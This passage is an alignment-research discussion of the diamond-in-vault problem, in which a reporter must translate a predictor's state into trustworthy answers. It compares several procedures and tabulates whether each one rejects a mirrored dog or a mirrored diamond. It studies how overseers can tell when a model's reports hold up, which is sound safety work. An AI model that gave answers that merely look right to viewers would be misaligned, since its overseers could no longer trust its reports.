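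That test gets the right result partly by luck. Quartz crystals, unlike diamonds, come in left-handed and right-handed forms. If all the known cases contained right-handed quartz, the test would reject a mirrored crystal, although its owner would care as little about the mirroring as the diamond's owner would. The example would therefore be stronger with quartz in the vault, because the test would treat the crystal and the dog alike, and treating them differently would require knowing what people want from each. But rejecting the crystal is a false alarm, and the test can reject both without any knowledge of what people value.

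The commenter replied to the dog example that every set of examples has a closure, a wider set of cases that certainly don't go too far. The closure would include anything that follows logically from the examples, and the enlargement would stop there. The writers had described one such step in another exchange. If a predictor reliably answers "Is the diamond in the left half of the vault?", every "yes" it gives is also a "yes" to "Is the diamond in the vault?" Steps like this don't require knowing what people value, but they are small, and they are safe only if the words keep their meaning. If the predictor answers "yes" when the left half holds only a heap of dust, that answer also wrongly implies that the diamond is in the vault.

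### The dog and the diamond under each procedure

The ideal test would reject the question about the mirrored dog and pass the one about the mirrored diamond. The post doesn't describe how the mirroring happens. If machines did it by taking the diamond apart, the result would be a rebuilt diamond, an unclear case for reasons unrelated to mirroring. The comparison here therefore assumes that the change happens in one step that leaves every atom next to its old neighbours, and that the forecast ends before the dog goes hungry.

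A reporter that can reply "no clear answer" learns from labels, and nobody has labelled a mirrored animal. If it has learned to answer as a viewer would, it will reply "yes" to both questions, because the dog looks lively and the stone sparkles. That reply is correct for the diamond but wrong for the dog.

A better version would predict what people would say if they knew what had happened. A one-line description is enough to make people hesitate about a rebuilt diamond, but not about the dog. Someone who knows no biochemistry and hears that machines turned the dog into its mirror image will picture a dog with its white paw on the other side and see nothing wrong. They will change their mind only if the description adds that the dog can't digest food. Someone has to pick out that consequence from countless others, such as which way the tail curls.

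The predictor itself might be able to identify which consequences matter to people. A predictor that has learned from footage of people with their pets may well be able to forecast which consequences would upset an owner. The labelled cases are only a small part of what the system has learned from, so it is less puzzling where knowledge of values could come from. The proposed procedure gives the reporter access to the predictor, and it doesn't prevent the predictor from having learned what people care about. But that knowledge would still have to be found in the predictor's state and translated, so the test would again need a trusted translator.

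Comparing translations gives a verdict that depends on the collection. Suppose that the designer has two reporters for the question "Is the dog healthy?":

- Body: the organs have their usual form and work as usual.
- Feeding: on ordinary dog food, the dog would keep its weight for a month.

Both fit the known cases, provided that these include no dog with healthy organs and a wasting disease. They give different answers for the mirrored dog, so the test rejects the question about it. To include Feeding, the designer only had to know that dogs must eat, and needn't have heard of chirality. The three meanings of "the same diamond" used earlier, based on material, history and build, all give a "yes" for the mirrored stone, at least if the cut is symmetrical, so the test approves that question. Both verdicts are ideal, and they come from ordinary knowledge about dogs and diamonds that the designer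 put into the two collections.

A designer who didn't want to rely on that knowledge could admit every reporter that fits the known cases. One of these would answer "yes" only if the diamond's flaws are in their original arrangement, not reversed. It fits every known case because no one has ever reversed a diamond, and it vetoes the mirrored stone. But other admitted reporters would veto nearly everything else.

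A strict check for usual causes rejects both plans. In the trusted cases, the dog looks well because it was well yesterday and little has happened to it since, or because a surgeon repaired one part and left the rest alone. With the mirrored dog, something has rearranged the entire body. The diamond fails in the same way. But an explanation might cover only why a dog with such a body stands up and wags its tail, and not how it got the body. Mirrored molecules interact with each other almost exactly as ordinary molecules do, so an explanation in terms of distances and forces would fit the mirrored dog as well as an ordinary one. The looser version with two sensors also accepts the mirrored dog, because the nearest common cause of the camera picture and the heart monitor reading is a living dog with a beating heart.

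| Procedure | Mirrored dog: "Is it healthy?" | Mirrored diamond: "Is it in the vault?" |
|---|---|---|
| Third answer, reporter imitates a viewer | Passes | Passes |
| Third answer, reporter predicts people's reaction to the consequences that matter | Refuses | Passes |
| Every reporter that fits the known cases has to agree | Refuses | Refuses |
| A few reporters chosen for dogs and for diamonds have to agree | Refuses | Passes |
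| Usual causes, strict version | Refuses | Refuses |
| Usual causes, nearest common cause of two sensors | Passes | Passes |

Both procedures that separate the dog from the diamond need a person, or a model of people, to supply what matters about each. The paper is right to that extent, but its claim that knowing when to stop takes the same understanding is too strong, since two other procedures refuse the dog without it. Those two also refuse the diamond, but the owner loses almost nothing as a result, because nobody needs a mirrored diamond.

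A strict check for usual causes does more harm when the dog has a fatal illness. Suppose the only treatment gives its cells an enzyme no dog has ever had. The check rejects this treatment for the same reason it rejects the mirroring, and the dog dies. To allow the enzyme but not the mirroring, the designer has to know that owners want a dog that can eat and play and don't care which enzymes it uses. People could label those preferences in an afternoon. It is harder to make sure the list is long enough, because an owner who has never heard of chirality may not think to write down that the dog should be able to live on food from Earth.
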